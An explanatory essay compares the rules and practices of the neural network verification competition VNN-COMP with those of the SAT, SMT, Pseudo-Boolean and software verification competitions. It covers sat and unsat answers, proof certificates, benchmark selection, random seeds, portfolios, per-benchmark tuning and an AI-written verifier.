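# What Neural Network Verification Competitions Took from SAT, SMT and Software Verification Competitions

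## Solver competitions and the problem neural network verifiers solve

In a solver competition, organisers run many programs on the same set of logical problems, under the same limits on time and memory, and rank the programs by what they solve. The programs come from automated reasoning, the branch of computer science that builds software to settle formal questions, such as whether a formula can be true or whether a piece of code can ever crash. Such competitions date from the early 1990s. In *Competitions and Empirical Evaluations in Automated Reasoning*, Fichte, Järvisalo and colleagues name fifteen major series whose organisers and other stakeholders met in October 2025 to share their experience. Among them are the SAT Competition, SMT-COMP and SV-COMP, which compare SAT solvers, SMT solvers and software verifiers respectively. The list does not include the International Verification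 of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP), a younger series for programs that prove properties of neural networks.

Participants at the meeting concluded that no universal method guarantees a fair competition, and that good practice depends on a competition's purpose and on the tools that enter it. The practices VNN-COMP could sensibly adopt from the older competitions therefore depend a good deal on the problem its entrants try to solve.

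### A search for a counterexample

For this purpose a neural network is a function N that takes a list of numbers x (pixel values, sensor readings) and returns another list, N(x). A neural network verifier receives N together with two conditions. The pre-condition φ picks out the inputs of interest, and the post-condition ψ describes the acceptable outputs. Brix, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *First Three Years of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP)*, define the task as proving that

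for every x: if x satisfies φ, then N(x) satisfies ψ,

or else finding an input for which this fails. They then borrow a habit from the SAT community and turn the statement round, so that it describes the failure:

there is an x such that x satisfies φ and N(x) does not satisfy ψ.

Such an x is a counterexample. If one exists, the instance is *sat* (satisfiable) and the property is false; otherwise, the instance is *unsat* and the property holds. Newcomers easily get this backwards because *sat* is the undesirable result for the network's owner.

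As a small example, suppose an image has two pixels, p = 0.7 and q = 0.4, and a network gives the label "cat" the score 2p and the label "dog" the score p + q. The network picks the label with the higher score, so it labels the image "cat", by 1.4 to 1.1. The robustness question is whether the label stays the same when each pixel shifts by at most ε. The cat's lead is 2p − (p + q) = p − q, and the worst shift lowers p by ε and raises q by ε, which leaves a lead of 0.3 − 2ε. With ε = 0.2 the lead can fall to −0.1, so the instance is sat. The counterexample is (0.5, 0.6), where "dog" scores 1.1 and "cat" scores 1.0. With ε = 0.1 the lead never drops below 0.1, so the instance is unsat.

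This shortcut does not work on real networks, because their layers contain nonlinear steps such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Verifiers work with bounds instead. Suppose a tool bounds the two scores separately for ε = 0.1. Then p lies between 0.6 and 0.8 and q between 0.3 and 0.5, so the cat scores at least 1.2 and the dog at most 1.3. These bounds do not rule out a higher score for the dog, although no single image produces both extremes, since the cat's minimum requires p = 0.6 and the dog's maximum requires p = 0.8. A tool that stops at these bounds can only return *unknown*.

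A tool that spends more time can cut the range of p into three pieces, 0.6 to 0.65, 0.65 to 0.7 and 0.7 to 0.8, and bound the scores again in each. The cat's minimum is now higher than the dog's maximum in every piece (1.2 against 1.15, 1.3 against 1.2, and 1.4 against 1.3). The pieces cover all permitted images, so the tool can return unsat. This method is called branch and bound, and the top two tools of 2021 and the top three of 2022 used it. With thousands of pixels and neurons, there can be too many pieces to check within any time limit, and the run then ends in a *timeout*.

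A *sound* verifier never gives a wrong answer, and a *complete* one always reaches sat or unsat if it has enough time and memory. Programs that only search for inputs that break a network are not complete, because failing to find such an input doesn't prove that none exists. In the toy case with ε = 0.2, only one in 32 permitted images is a dog, so ten random samples would miss all the dogs nearly three times in four.

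The 2026 entrants differed in whether their methods were sound, according to the developers' descriptions reproduced in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal baseline, runs an attack, then computes bounds, and returns unknown when the bounds are too loose, so its method is sound in principle but incomplete. SobolBox estimates the range of a network's outputs from sampled and optimised points. The true range may be wider, and SobolBox's developer calls its unsat answers "high-confidence but unsound". A competition can judge soundness only from the answers a solver gives. In *21st International Satisfiability Modulo Theories Competition (SMT-COMP 2026)*, the organisers, Winterer, Jonáš and Kolárik (2026), call a solver sound in a division if it gave no wrong answers there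 on instances whose answers they already knew.

### Why an unsat answer is harder to check

Anyone can check a sat answer by running the network once on the pair (0.5, 0.6), reading the scores, and confirming that neither pixel changed by more than the allowed amount, although rounding can affect the result. An unsat answer is a statement about every permitted input, so testing a million inputs without finding a counterexample does not prove it.

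The organisers of the 2026 Pseudo-Boolean Competition, for solvers that handle arithmetic constraints over 0-1 variables, put a warning about this above their results. PB Competition's *PB'26 competition WBO* (2026) explains that a checking program tests every solution a solver reports, so the sat answers "are the only ones that are guaranteed to be true". For an unsat answer, the organisers can only check whether another solver found a solution, so they cannot detect the error if every solver misses it.

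The remedy is to ask for evidence that a simpler program can check. In the toy case, the three pieces would be enough evidence. A checker has to confirm that they cover the whole range of p and redo six small calculations, but it doesn't need to know how the verifier found the split. The SAT Competition requires this kind of evidence, called a proof certificate. According to SAT Competition's *Output Format* (2026), each main-track solver must write a proof of unsatisfiability to a file, which then passes through a verified checker.

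### The four competitions

A SAT solver takes a formula built from true-or-false variables with *and*, *or* and *not*, and decides whether any choice of values makes it true. The present series of SAT competitions began in 2002, after three early competitions in 1992, 1993 and 1996. *The Results of SAT Competition 2025* (Codel, Fazekas and colleagues, 2025) counts seventeen SAT Competitions, five SAT Races and one SAT Challenge since then. In 2025 the main track had 400 instances and 26 sequential solvers, and another eight solvers ran in parallel. For 2026 the organisers planned 300 to 600 instances with a limit of 5,000 seconds each, according to SAT Competition's *Competition Tracks*. The winning sequential solver in 2026 solved 276 instances. The parallel winner, on 32 cores and with a limit of 1,000 seconds, solved 300, according to *Our FLoC 2026* (2026), a news post by SAtRes, a research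 group that helped to build it.

**SMT-COMP.** A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver answers the same kind of question for richer formulas, whose variables may be integers, real numbers, arrays or fixed-width bit patterns. The competition started in 2005 and reached its 21st edition in 2026, with five tracks and a limit of 20 minutes per instance in each. Running the 2025 edition took 9.98 years of processor time, and the organisers cut the number of instances for 2026 to keep the competition manageable. SMT-COMP's *Competition results for the QF_ABV logic in the Single Query Track* (2025) lists 7,574 instances in a single category, for formulas about arrays and bit patterns. The winner, Bitwuzla, solved all but 19.

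**SV-COMP** has compared software verifiers every year since 2012. A software verifier reads a program and a property, such as memory safety, the absence of integer overflows or the guarantee that the program eventually stops, and decides whether every possible run of the program respects that property. *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB* (Beyer and Strejček, 2026) reports 36,402 tasks (called instances in the other competitions) with C programs and 1,731 with Java programs for the 2026 edition. That edition evaluated 61 verifiers for C and ran 16 validators, which are separate programs that try to confirm a verifier's verdict from its witness, the evidence the verifier produces. The C verifiers generated 229,118 witnesses for the validators to examine.

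In 2026, 11 teams entered 13 tools in VNN-COMP, which had 3,618 instances, about a tenth of the number of C tasks in SV-COMP. The instances were grouped into 30 benchmarks, which are sets of related instances. Most benchmarks come from researchers and companies with an application in mind, such as aircraft collision avoidance, power grids or image recognition. The networks had from about a hundred to 138 million parameters. Teams receive each network in ONNX, a standard file format for trained networks, and each specification in VNN-LIB. The first version of VNN-LIB was a subset of SMT-LIB, the input language of SMT solvers. VNN-LIB 2.0, released in 2026, has a formal grammar and can express properties that involve several networks.

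### VNN-COMP's editions

On the VNN-COMP website, the competition's history starts in 2019, when a workshop at an AAAI spring symposium prepared the way for it. The first competition was held in 2020.

- **2020:** Eight teams took part in a "friendly competition" with five benchmarks and no winner. Each team used its own machines, which had anywhere from 4 to 40 CPUs and from 16 to 756 GB of memory, so nobody could compare the running times.
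- **2021:** The organisers ran all tools themselves on rented Amazon cloud machines of equal cost, introduced ONNX and VNN-LIB as common formats, and scored the results. Twelve teams took part, and α,β-CROWN won.
- **2022:** An automated pipeline let teams install and test their tools on the competition's machines as often as they liked. Eleven teams took part, with twelve benchmarks, and α,β-CROWN won again. A tool that reported sat now had to back a disputed answer with a concrete counterexample.
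- **2023:** The organisers enlarged the set of benchmarks.
- **2024:** The competition split into two scored tracks. A benchmark enters the regular track if at least half of the participating tool teams vote for it; one with fewer votes, but at least one, goes to the extended track.
- **2025:** The sixth edition took place in Zagreb and kept the two tracks.
- **2026:** The seventh edition took place in Lisbon in July. VNN-LIB 2.0 came into use, the organisers tightened the checks on counterexamples and published their evaluation platform, and α,β-CROWN took first place.

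### What does not carry over

SAT solvers work with true and false values, so they have no numbers to round. Neural networks compute with floating-point numbers, which keep only a limited number of digits, while many verification algorithms reason about exact real numbers. For the toy image with ε = 0.15, the two labels tie at p = q = 0.55 in exact arithmetic, which violates the property that the cat must be strictly ahead. A computer stores 0.55 only approximately, and an error in the last digit can put either label in front. A proof can therefore be right about the idealised network but wrong about the program that runs. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that even the organisers' check of a counterexample is a finite-precision calculation, and that the verdict in a borderline case can change with the details of the execution. Some developers try to account for rounding. PyRAT's developers,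 at the French research institute CEA-List, describe their verifier as sound for floating-point arithmetic on a CPU. The issue also arises in software verification, and SV-COMP has a category of C programs with floating-point numbers.

Hardware is another obstacle. In 2020 every VNN-COMP team used ordinary processors (CPUs). By 2022 the top three all chose machines with a graphics processor (GPU), which evaluates bounds for many pieces of a problem at once. In 2026 the tools in the first eight places all ran on the same GPU machine, though NNV, in fifth place, uses the GPU for only one of its methods. The older competitions base their measurements on CPU time and memory, and CPU time barely reflects work done on a GPU.

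Judging the answers depends most on what the organisers know in advance. Every SV-COMP verification task carries its expected result. The SAT Competition's organisers listed 62 of their 400 instances in 2025 as having unknown status, which was workable because an unsat answer counts as solved only if a proof checker accepts it. VNN-COMP mostly lacks both expected results and proof checking. Ladner and colleagues state that the true answer to an instance is generally not known beforehand, and that when tools disagree, the one that reports sat must show a valid counterexample. If it cannot, or if no tool reports sat, a wrong unsat answer earns the same ten points as a correct one.

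## Choosing the test problems

A competition's ranking depends on its mix of problems. At the October 2025 meeting of competition organisers, the panel on test sets noted that organisers often draw problems from areas where current tools already do well, and that a small group of contributors can shape a whole set. Fichte and colleagues also record a worry that when the same problems return every year, developers overfit, adapting their programs to those problems at the expense of the general task. The older competitions have rules against these risks for each stage of building a test set. VNN-COMP has fewer such rules and leaves more of the work to its participants.

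### Collecting problems

The SAT Competition requires its entrants to submit test problems. In 2026 every Main Track team had to submit 20 instances that had not appeared in earlier competitions. At least ten had to be "interesting", meaning that MiniSat, a small, old solver, could not solve them within a minute but the team's own solver could solve them within an hour. The second condition slightly favours the submitting team, because its solver can solve every instance that meets it. The organisers reduce this advantage by taking problems from everybody. In 2025 they used at most 20 instances per participant, or 5% of the set of 400. Codel and colleagues count 184 new submissions in that set, 116 older ones that previous competitions had left unused, and 100 from an anniversary track.

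SMT-COMP and SV-COMP rely on large public collections. SMT-COMP takes its instances from SMT-LIB, the SMT community's shared library, and prefers those with an application outside SMT research. SV-COMP's set of C tasks grew by about 3,000 between 2025 and 2026, and Beyer and Strejček also considered 254 tasks written in SV-LIB, a new input format.

Tool teams and outsiders propose whole benchmarks for VNN-COMP, supplying the networks, the specifications and a timeout for every instance. The timeouts in one benchmark may total at most six hours, so a proposer has to choose between many short instances and a few long ones. The safeNLP benchmark, on sentence classifiers, has 1,080 instances of 20 seconds each, exactly six hours in total. ACAS Xu, the aircraft collision-avoidance benchmark, has 186 instances whose original verification times ranged from seconds to days. Each now has a timeout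 of 116 seconds, which keeps the total just under six hours. The organisers do not apply the cap strictly. In the statistics that Ladner and colleagues give for 2026, the timeouts total 15 hours for LinearizeNN, an aircraft-taxiing benchmark, and 11.5 hours for ml4acopf, a power-grid benchmark.

In 2021 each team could propose one benchmark. In 2022 each could submit or endorse two, which let companies contribute without entering a tool. The 2026 rules printed by Ladner and colleagues set no such limit, and a few groups now supply many of the benchmarks. The α,β-CROWN team proposed seven of the 24 benchmarks in the regular track, which contain 1,006 of the track's 3,373 instances. At least 13 of the 24 came from people who also entered a tool that year. A team that trained a network knows it better than its rivals do, though somebody has to build the benchmarks and these figures are not evidence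 of foul play. Other competitions guard against this kind of influence. The Pseudo-Boolean Competition, for example, allows no submitter more than 5% of the instances.

### Voting on the benchmarks

VNN-COMP's entrants also decide which proposed benchmarks count most, since a benchmark needs votes from half the tool participants to enter the regular track. In 2025 each tool team had one vote, and VNN-COMP published the vote results with the final list. Every regular-track benchmark is worth up to 100 points in the overall ranking, so a team gains by voting for benchmarks that suit its own tool.

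There is still a reasonable case for the vote, because it stops a single proposer from making everyone support an unusual kind of network. Brix and colleagues noticed that many more teams registered than submitted a tool, and suspected that the effort of supporting so many different benchmarks put newcomers off.

In 2026, six benchmarks were in the extended track. Four of them supply their specifications only in the new VNN-LIB 2.0 format, and a fifth has a network with 1.2 million inputs. Only six of the 13 tools have a score in that track. The organisers rank tools on the regular track alone, so Bright, a verifier from the University of Kent, finished seventh with 1,000.5 points, ahead of n2v, from Vanderbilt University, with 984.5. Adding n2v's 178 points from the extended track would have put it ahead of Bright.

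The organisers of the Model Checking Contest, which compares tools that analyse models of concurrent systems, keep new models confidential until every tool has been submitted. The people who run the call for models do not enter tools. Full secrecy would disadvantage neural network verifiers more, because a new network may contain a type of layer that a tool has never supported. The tool would then score nothing for reasons that have little to do with its ability to prove things. A compromise would be to announce the layer types early and let people without a tool in the competition choose the benchmarks.

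### Filtering by difficulty

An instance does not help distinguish between tools if every tool solves it immediately or none can solve it. SMT-COMP removes an instance from its main track if all solvers solved it in under a second in the 2018 to 2024 editions. This rule is cautious, because one slow solver is enough to keep an instance in.

*Benchmarks selection*, by CRIL, the French laboratory that runs the Pseudo-Boolean Competition, gives a more elaborate definition of an easy instance. The competition introduced it in 2026 because solvers had finished many of the 2025 instances very quickly. An instance is easy if all five solvers in a reference group solve it within 60 seconds. Three of them are the largest contributors to the virtual best solver, an imaginary tool that matches the best real entrant on each instance. The other two are the general-purpose solvers that came last in the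 previous ranking. The organisers included these two to avoid a strong bias towards the best solvers. In the main decision track, the largest contributor had solved 406 instances, the second added 34 that the first had missed, and the third, Sat4j, added nine more. Sat4j had also come last among the general-purpose solvers, so a weak solver can still solve problems that strong ones miss. By this definition, 35.5% of the track's collection was easy, and the organisers limited easy instances to 20% of the selection.

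In VNN-COMP, each proposer filters the instances, often with a single method. For the CIFAR-100 image benchmark, the α,β-CROWN team removed the images that CROWN, the basic bound calculation in its tool, could verify by itself. For its benchmark of vision transformers, it also removed images for which a standard attack found a counterexample. The team acknowledges that this second filter leaves almost no sat instances, so the benchmark may fail to expose a tool that wrongly answers unsat. For that reason, the team left in about 18% of instances with counterexamples in CIFAR-100.

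The most systematic filter in the 2026 edition belongs to a benchmark called Challenging Certified Training, by Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University, one of the organisers. It uses six image classifiers whose training made them easier to certify. Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN in its standard configuration on 10,000 robustness properties per network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds each, and sorted the results by run time. From each network he then sampled ten instances:

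| α,β-CROWN's run time | Instances per network | Instances in total |
|---|---|---|
| up to 10 seconds | 2 | 12 |
| 10 to 100 seconds | 2 | 12 |
| 100 to 1,000 seconds | 3 | 18 |
| no answer after 1,000 seconds | 3 | 18 |

The method gives a good spread of difficulty, but it measures difficulty for only one tool, which puts that tool at a disadvantage. Suppose tools A and B each solve 80 of 100 instances and their failures are unrelated, so B solves 80% of the instances A fails. On a test of seven instances that A solves and three that it doesn't, A scores seven and B scores eight on average, although the tools are equally good. In Kaulen's data, α,β-CROWN ran out of time on 2,994 of 60,000 properties, about 5%. Such instances make up 30% of the benchmark, and no instance was chosen because a competing tool failed on it.

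The bias is probably smaller in practice than in this example. Tools built on similar methods tend to fail on the same instances, so the filter also hurts α,β-CROWN's close relatives and mainly helps tools that work differently. The α,β-CROWN team could also adjust its settings for the competition, whereas Kaulen had used the standard ones. However, the benchmark's six-hour budget leaves an average of 360 seconds per instance, so α,β-CROWN might not have solved all 18 instances that had taken it between 100 and 1,000 seconds. Filtering with several dissimilar tools, as the Pseudo-Boolean Competition does, would reduce the bias but takes a lot of computing. The timeouts alone in Kaulen's run amount to almost 35 days of running time. Drawing a random subset of the properties first and running several tools only on that subset would take less.

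### Sampling and random seeds

After filtering, SMT-COMP still has far more instances than it can run, and they are very unevenly distributed among logics, the classes of formulas that SMT-LIB distinguishes. Winterer and colleagues sample according to the size n of each logic:

- up to 300 instances: all of them
- 301 to 600: 300 of them
- 601 to 1,000: half of them
- more than 1,000: 500 + (n − 1,000)/10

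Under this rule, a logic with 5,000 instances contributes 500 + 4,000/10 = 900, or 18%, while one with 400 contributes 300, or 75%. The rule limits the computation the competition needs and keeps the largest collections from outweighing the small ones. In logics with more than 600 instances, the organisers first pick one instance from every new family (a group of instances with a common origin), so the selection always includes new material.

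Anyone who controls the random choice of problems could repeat it until the selection favoured a particular solver. SMT-COMP prevents this with a seed that nobody controls. Every entrant submits a whole number with its solver, and the organisers add these numbers up (modulo 2³⁰). They then take the opening value of the New York Stock Exchange Composite Index on a trading day fixed in the timetable, multiply it by 100, drop any decimals and add the result to the sum. If three entrants chose 12, 500 and 7,000 and the index opened at 20,123.45, the seed would be 7,512 + 2,012,345 = 2,019,857. The Pseudo-Boolean Competition used a simpler seed, 2026, and published its selection program and input lists so anyone can repeat the draw.

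In 2021 the VNN-COMP organisers encouraged proposers to supply a script that generates new random instances for the final evaluation, and in 2022 they made randomisation mandatory. In 2026 they still asked proposers for "seed-based instance generation" on the competition's website. The organisers do not explain how they choose the seed, either there or in the rules in their 2026 report. They could copy SMT-COMP's method with almost no effort.

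A new seed also changes some benchmarks only partly or not at all. In CIFAR-100, it can select different images from the test set, but the two networks stay the same. ACAS Xu has the same 186 instances whatever the seed, because it always checks four properties on each of 45 networks and six more properties on one network each. Developers can therefore prepare for particular networks, and the next section discusses how far the rules allow this.

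### Disguising the instances

A solver could cheat by recognising a file and looking up the answer. SMT-COMP therefore passes its files through a scrambler, a program that changes how each problem is written and deletes the descriptive lines. The rules treat any attempt to identify problems by their syntax as cheating.

The VNN-COMP rules include no equivalent to scrambling. The nearest thing is ReluSplitter, a program from George Mason University that supplies one of the 2026 benchmarks. It rewrites the network in an existing instance into one that computes the same function but is harder to verify. It does this by breaking up stable neurons, which are ReLU neurons that stay on one side of zero for every permitted input, so a verifier can treat them as linear steps. A scrambler should leave the difficulty unchanged, but ReluSplitter's developers wanted to make old benchmarks difficult again,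 and they tripled the timeouts of the rewritten instances.

A scrambler for networks could reorder the neurons within a hidden layer, together with their weights, which leaves the function mathematically unchanged. In a computer, however, this also changes the order in which the next layer adds up its inputs, and rounding can then shift the last digits of the output. Scrambling alone could therefore turn an instance close to the boundary from unsat to sat. Renaming the inputs, the outputs and the file would be harmless, but it would hide very little from a tool that inspects the weights.

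The same problem can also enter a collection twice in different forms. The Pseudo-Boolean Competition removes only files that are identical byte for byte, and its organisers acknowledge that they miss copies with reordered constraints or renamed variables. In *Efficient Identification of Isomorphic SAT Instances*, Iser and Gehm (2026) treat a SAT formula as a graph that links its clauses to their variables, and compute a signature that does not depend on names or order. A similar signature for networks would show how many nominally different VNN-COMP instances are the same.

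### Freezing the set

How much entrants know about the problems depends on when the organisers close the set. From 2026 onwards, SMT-COMP selects problems from the previous year's release of SMT-LIB, so that all developers have had the same chance to study the library. SAT Competition (2026) set a deadline of 19 April for instances and 26 April for solvers. In March, the organisers had already released the script that compiles the set. A team therefore has its own 20 instances well in advance, but little time to react to anyone else's.

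VNN-COMP gives its entrants several weeks to prepare after the benchmarks are chosen. In 2025 the organisers finalised the list of benchmarks on 21 June and accepted tools until 14 July. For 2026, Wooding (2026), in *VNN-COMP'26 Call for Participation*, scheduled the benchmark vote for 29 May and the tool deadline for 30 June. During these weeks every team can practise on the benchmarks that will count, with only the final instances hidden. Müller, Brix and colleagues (2022), in *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)*, report that participants chose their tools' parameters before the final test sets became public. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report the same for 2025.

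### Old benchmarks and progress from year to year

Reusing a benchmark can show how the field advances, but after a few years the tools have solved most of its instances. The organisers kept one benchmark from 2020, cifar2020, as an unscored extra in 2021 and 2022, but by then so few instances remained unsolved that it could hardly show further improvement.

Many of today's benchmarks are also old. Fifteen of the 24 in the 2026 regular track have a year between 2022 and 2024 in their names. SuperSimple, the minimal baseline tool, gives a rough idea of how much of the track has become easy, and its developer entered it partly for this purpose. It solved 1,551 instances, against 3,164 for α,β-CROWN. It found 1,007 counterexamples, 85% as many as α,β-CROWN, but proved only 544 properties, 27% as many. A plain attack is thus enough for most of the sat instances that anyone can solve, and good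 verifiers differ from simple ones mainly on the unsat instances. In 2021, a counterexample that a simple attack could find earned only one point instead of ten, but the organisers dropped this distinction in 2022.

Replacing old benchmarks restores the difficulty but makes results from different years hard to compare. α,β-CROWN solved 2,575 regular-track instances in 2025 and 3,164 in 2026, but the track had grown from 16 benchmarks to 24. Scores are not comparable either, since each benchmark's points are relative to the best tool on it that year. α,β-CROWN took 97.9% of the available points in 2025 and 97.7% in 2026, and it would have scored about the same if every tool had doubled in strength.

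NeuralSAT fell from second place with 89% of the available points to fourth with 72%, although its developers list the same version of the code for both years. If that entry is right (they may have left an old line in the description), the program lost ground because the problems and its rivals changed. Part of the loss came from penalties, as the organisers counted 94 of its answers as wrong, compared with five in 2025.

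To track progress between years, Brix and colleagues proposed in 2023 that the organisers choose one challenging and representative benchmark each year and keep it, with points attached, in later editions. This would burden entrants less than carrying every old benchmark forward. Kaulen and colleagues still listed scored benchmarks as an idea for the future, as did Ladner and colleagues a year later. For results to be comparable, timeouts and hardware would also have to stay fixed, and developers would have to avoid tuning their tools for the benchmark. Brix and colleagues point out that some tools are so heavily optimised for the current year's problems that running them on another year's set gives no meaningful measure of progress.

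## Who may enter, and how far a tool may be tuned

A ranking gives credit to the people behind a tool, so organisers have to decide when a tool counts as an entrant's own work. Suppose solvers A and B each solve 70 of 100 instances, 55 of them in common, so together they solve 85. Anybody could write a short script, known as a portfolio, that runs A and B side by side. If the time limit leaves room for both, the portfolio wins with 85. A user might be happy with it, but the developers of A and B would finish behind someone who contributed nothing to solving methods.

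### Portfolios and borrowed solvers

The SAT Competition bans "pure portfolios", which combine two or more core solvers from different groups of authors. Other combinations must join different methods, such as systematic search and local search, and two settings of the same method don't qualify. These restrictions don't apply to teams that wrote every component themselves or to the Cloud Track.

Entrants can still build on other people's work. The SAtRes group at KIT (2026) reports that satsuma-iter+kissat won the 2026 main track. Satsuma is a symmetry breaker, which looks for interchangeable parts of a formula so that the solver, here Kissat, does not have to search equivalent cases repeatedly. Satsuma does not solve formulas by itself, so the pair is not a portfolio. Entrants who reuse code do not need to ask permission or name the original developers as co-authors, provided the copyright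 allows the reuse.

SMT-COMP has more detailed definitions. Winterer and colleagues separate three ways of using somebody else's solver:

- A portfolio solver runs two or more SMT solvers on the same problem. Only the Parallel Track admits it.
- A wrapper tool hands subtasks to other solvers, for example a subproblem in a simpler logic. It may not call another solver on a problem in the logic of the instance itself.
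- A derived tool extends a single solver by a different group, called the base solver, perhaps with new preprocessing or a new way of choosing strategies. It may call the base solver on the whole problem.

Derived tools are awkward because a small change to an excellent solver can produce a winner. In 2025 SMT-COMP began requiring the base solver to run alongside the derived one, to assess what the changes contribute. Under the 2026 rules, a derived solver can win a division only if its PAR-2 score, which counts an unsolved instance as twice the time limit, is at least 10% better than the base solver's. Otherwise the organisers credit the success to the base solver, though they still publish the derived solver's results.

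How hard it is to improve a base solver's score by 10% depends on the division. Suppose a base solver solves 80 of 100 instances in 100 seconds each. With SMT-COMP's limit of 1,200 seconds, doubled for unsolved instances, its score is 80 × 100 + 20 × 2,400 = 56,000, and a derived solver has to reach 50,400 or less. Doubling the speed on all 80 instances only lowers the score to 52,000. Solving two more instances at the original speed gives 51,400, which is still too high, and solving three more gives 49,100, which is enough. If the base solver already solves 98 instances, its score is 14,600, and a derived solver that is 15% faster passes without solving anything new. The rule is therefore weakest where the base solver is almost perfect, which is also where an outsider has least to add. The rule also leaves a gap in the awards for the whole competition, which a derived solver can win after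 passing the 10% test in just one division, even if most of its points elsewhere come from unchanged code.

SV-COMP's organisers run meta verifiers and publish their scores but do not rank them. In the definition that Beyer and Strejček quote, a meta verifier combines at least two existing verification components, and each of its results could have been computed by one of those components alone. In 2026, Nacpa, a meta verifier from LMU Munich, went unranked with 21,627 points in the overall C category, close to the 22,079 of Mopsa, a ranked verifier. Tools that share a framework can still be ranked. UAutomizer, UTaipan and several relatives are all ranked, although they all build on the Ultimate framework. According to SV-COMP's *Submission* page, a tool qualifies if it differs from the other entrants in concept or implementation.

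### Shared code in VNN-COMP

The 2026 VNN-COMP rules, as printed by Ladner and colleagues, have no clause on portfolios, wrappers or derived tools, and several entrants are closely related. SuperSimple calls auto_LiRPA, the bound-computation library that the α,β-CROWN team wrote for its own verifier. Bright and Vibecheck use methods from the same team's papers, although Bright's developers wrote their code in a different framework, JAX. Vanderbilt University entered both NNV and n2v, a Python rewrite of NNV.

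None of this looks like an abuse. SuperSimple is only a baseline, and it scored 665 points against α,β-CROWN's 2,344. Reimplementing a published method is ordinary research, and the older competitions would allow it. The gap in the rules would matter if somebody added a stronger attack to α,β-CROWN's public code and entered the result under a new name, or ran α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck together to collect the points of both. SMT-COMP's organisers would ask for the base solver in the first case, and SV-COMP's would leave the combination unranked. VNN-COMP's printed rules would allow either entry to take first place.

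Brix and colleagues were more open to portfolios than the SAT organisers were. They proposed a separate category for meta-solvers, which pick among existing methods, to find out whether such tools clearly beat individual ones. Their reservation was that many successful verifiers already contain several strategies. The 2026 edition has no meta-solver category.

Gurobi, a commercial optimiser, is not a neural network verifier, so most people would regard it as a component, much like a SAT solver called by an SMT solver. But for small networks, the α,β-CROWN team tightens the bounds with its own methods and then also writes the verification problem as an optimisation problem over whole and real numbers. A general-purpose optimiser does much of the final work. SMT-COMP requires entrants to acknowledge the outside tools they call. VNN-COMP reports list the licences each verifier needs, which is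 less informative because a licence does not show how many instances depended on the optimiser.

Organisers may also enter. The 2026 VNN-COMP report has nine authors, six of whom belong to teams behind seven of the 13 tools. Such overlap is hard to avoid in a small field, and SMT-COMP has the same problem, as two of its three organisers develop SMT solvers. But SMT-COMP's rules disclose these ties and exclude organisers who have entered a solver from decisions about faulty instances and unclear rules. VNN-COMP's printed rules have no equivalent, but one would be easy to add.

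### One configuration or many

Choosing a verifier's settings well can matter as much as having a good algorithm. These settings include which bounding method to try first, how long to search for counterexamples, when to start splitting the problem, and how many pieces to send to the GPU at once.

SV-COMP allows each tool one global set of parameters for all categories, and developers who write a paper about their entry must define that set in full. A tool may still adapt to the program it is given, and several entrants list algorithm selection among their techniques. The adaptation must happen inside the tool, so users also benefit from it on new programs. The SAT Competition treats the same solver with different command-line options as different solvers, and a person may co-author up to four in the Main Track. A team can therefore enter four configurations, but each must run on every instance.

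VNN-COMP lets teams choose settings for each benchmark. Brix and colleagues report that in 2022 teams also tuned for each network, using its statistics. A tool could read the number of layers or neurons and load the settings that had worked best on a network of that shape. In 2026, the NNV team chose the first step of its analysis for each benchmark based on the sizes of the network and its input, while Agate's developer changed only the batch size, reducing it for large models.

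The case for tuning is that it shows the best a method can do. A company that must certify a single aircraft controller would presumably spend weeks on the settings as well. In 2023, however, Brix and colleagues doubted that the results help people who lack expertise in the tools, because performance can vary significantly with the settings, and choosing them well is very hard without detailed knowledge of the tool. They suggested restricting tuning for some or all benchmarks, so that developers would build tools that tune themselves. They also suggested generating random networks as well as random specifications, so that there would be no fixed network to tune for. The 2026 report still lists reducing the amount of tuning among its ideas for future competitions.

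The α,β-CROWN team keeps two versions of its code. It says the submitted version is only for reproducing the competition results and directs everyone else to the main version. The competition therefore ranks a different version from the one the team recommends for ordinary use. The difference between them may be small, but the competition doesn't measure it.

NeuralSAT's developers say their tool requires no tuning and "works out of the box" on the wide range of VNN-COMP benchmarks. If so, its fourth place, despite the penalties for wrong answers, shows that a tool can do fairly well with a single configuration. The ranking doesn't reveal how much the other teams gained from their settings, because NeuralSAT also uses different algorithms.

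A direct test would be to run each tool twice on the same instances, once with its competition settings and once with a single configuration. The timeouts in the 2026 regular track add up to 132 hours, so a second run of one tool would take at most that long, apart from startup time. At the 2022 cloud price of roughly three dollars an hour, that is about 400 dollars per tool. Even rerunning only the top three would show whether their order depends on tuning.

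SV-COMP's rule has limits too, because its tasks are public and developers can test against them before the final evaluation. In 2026 the organisers carried out 7.5 million verification runs in the training phase, using 53 years of CPU time, and about 1.07 million runs in the evaluation, using nine years. A team can use the training results to fit its one configuration to the tasks that will be scored. VNN-COMP hides some of the final instances but lets a team fit a separate configuration to every family of problems. The SV-COMP arrangement seems more informative for somebody choosing a tool for a new problem, since that person will have a single tool and no practice set.

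### Tools written by AI

In 2026 the SAT Competition and VNN-COMP treated AI-written programs differently. The SAT Competition created subcategories for AI-generated and AI-tuned solvers in its Main, Experimental, Parallel and Cloud tracks. These solvers follow the same rules as the others but cannot win the regular prizes, and the best in each track receives a separate award. VNN-COMP has no such subcategories, and a verifier written largely by an AI system came second.

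That verifier is Vibecheck, by Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University. They call it "vibe-coded", a term for software made by telling an AI what to build and leaving most of the programming to it. They built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, mostly using the model Opus 4.8. It combines well-known techniques, including several ways of bounding a network's outputs and a search that divides the problem into pieces on the GPU. They describe the GPU search as "maybe new".

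Vibecheck came second in the regular track with 2,278.6 points, 65 fewer than α,β-CROWN and 465 more than PyRAT. It solved 3,108 instances, 56 fewer than the winner, and also came second in the extended track. The same group's older verifier, nnenum, has competed since 2020 and finished fourth in 2022. In 2026 it solved 1,378 instances and came eleventh. The comparison somewhat favors Vibecheck, because nnenum runs only on CPUs and took part in about half as many benchmarks. Still, two people with an AI agent overtook nearly every established tool within two months.

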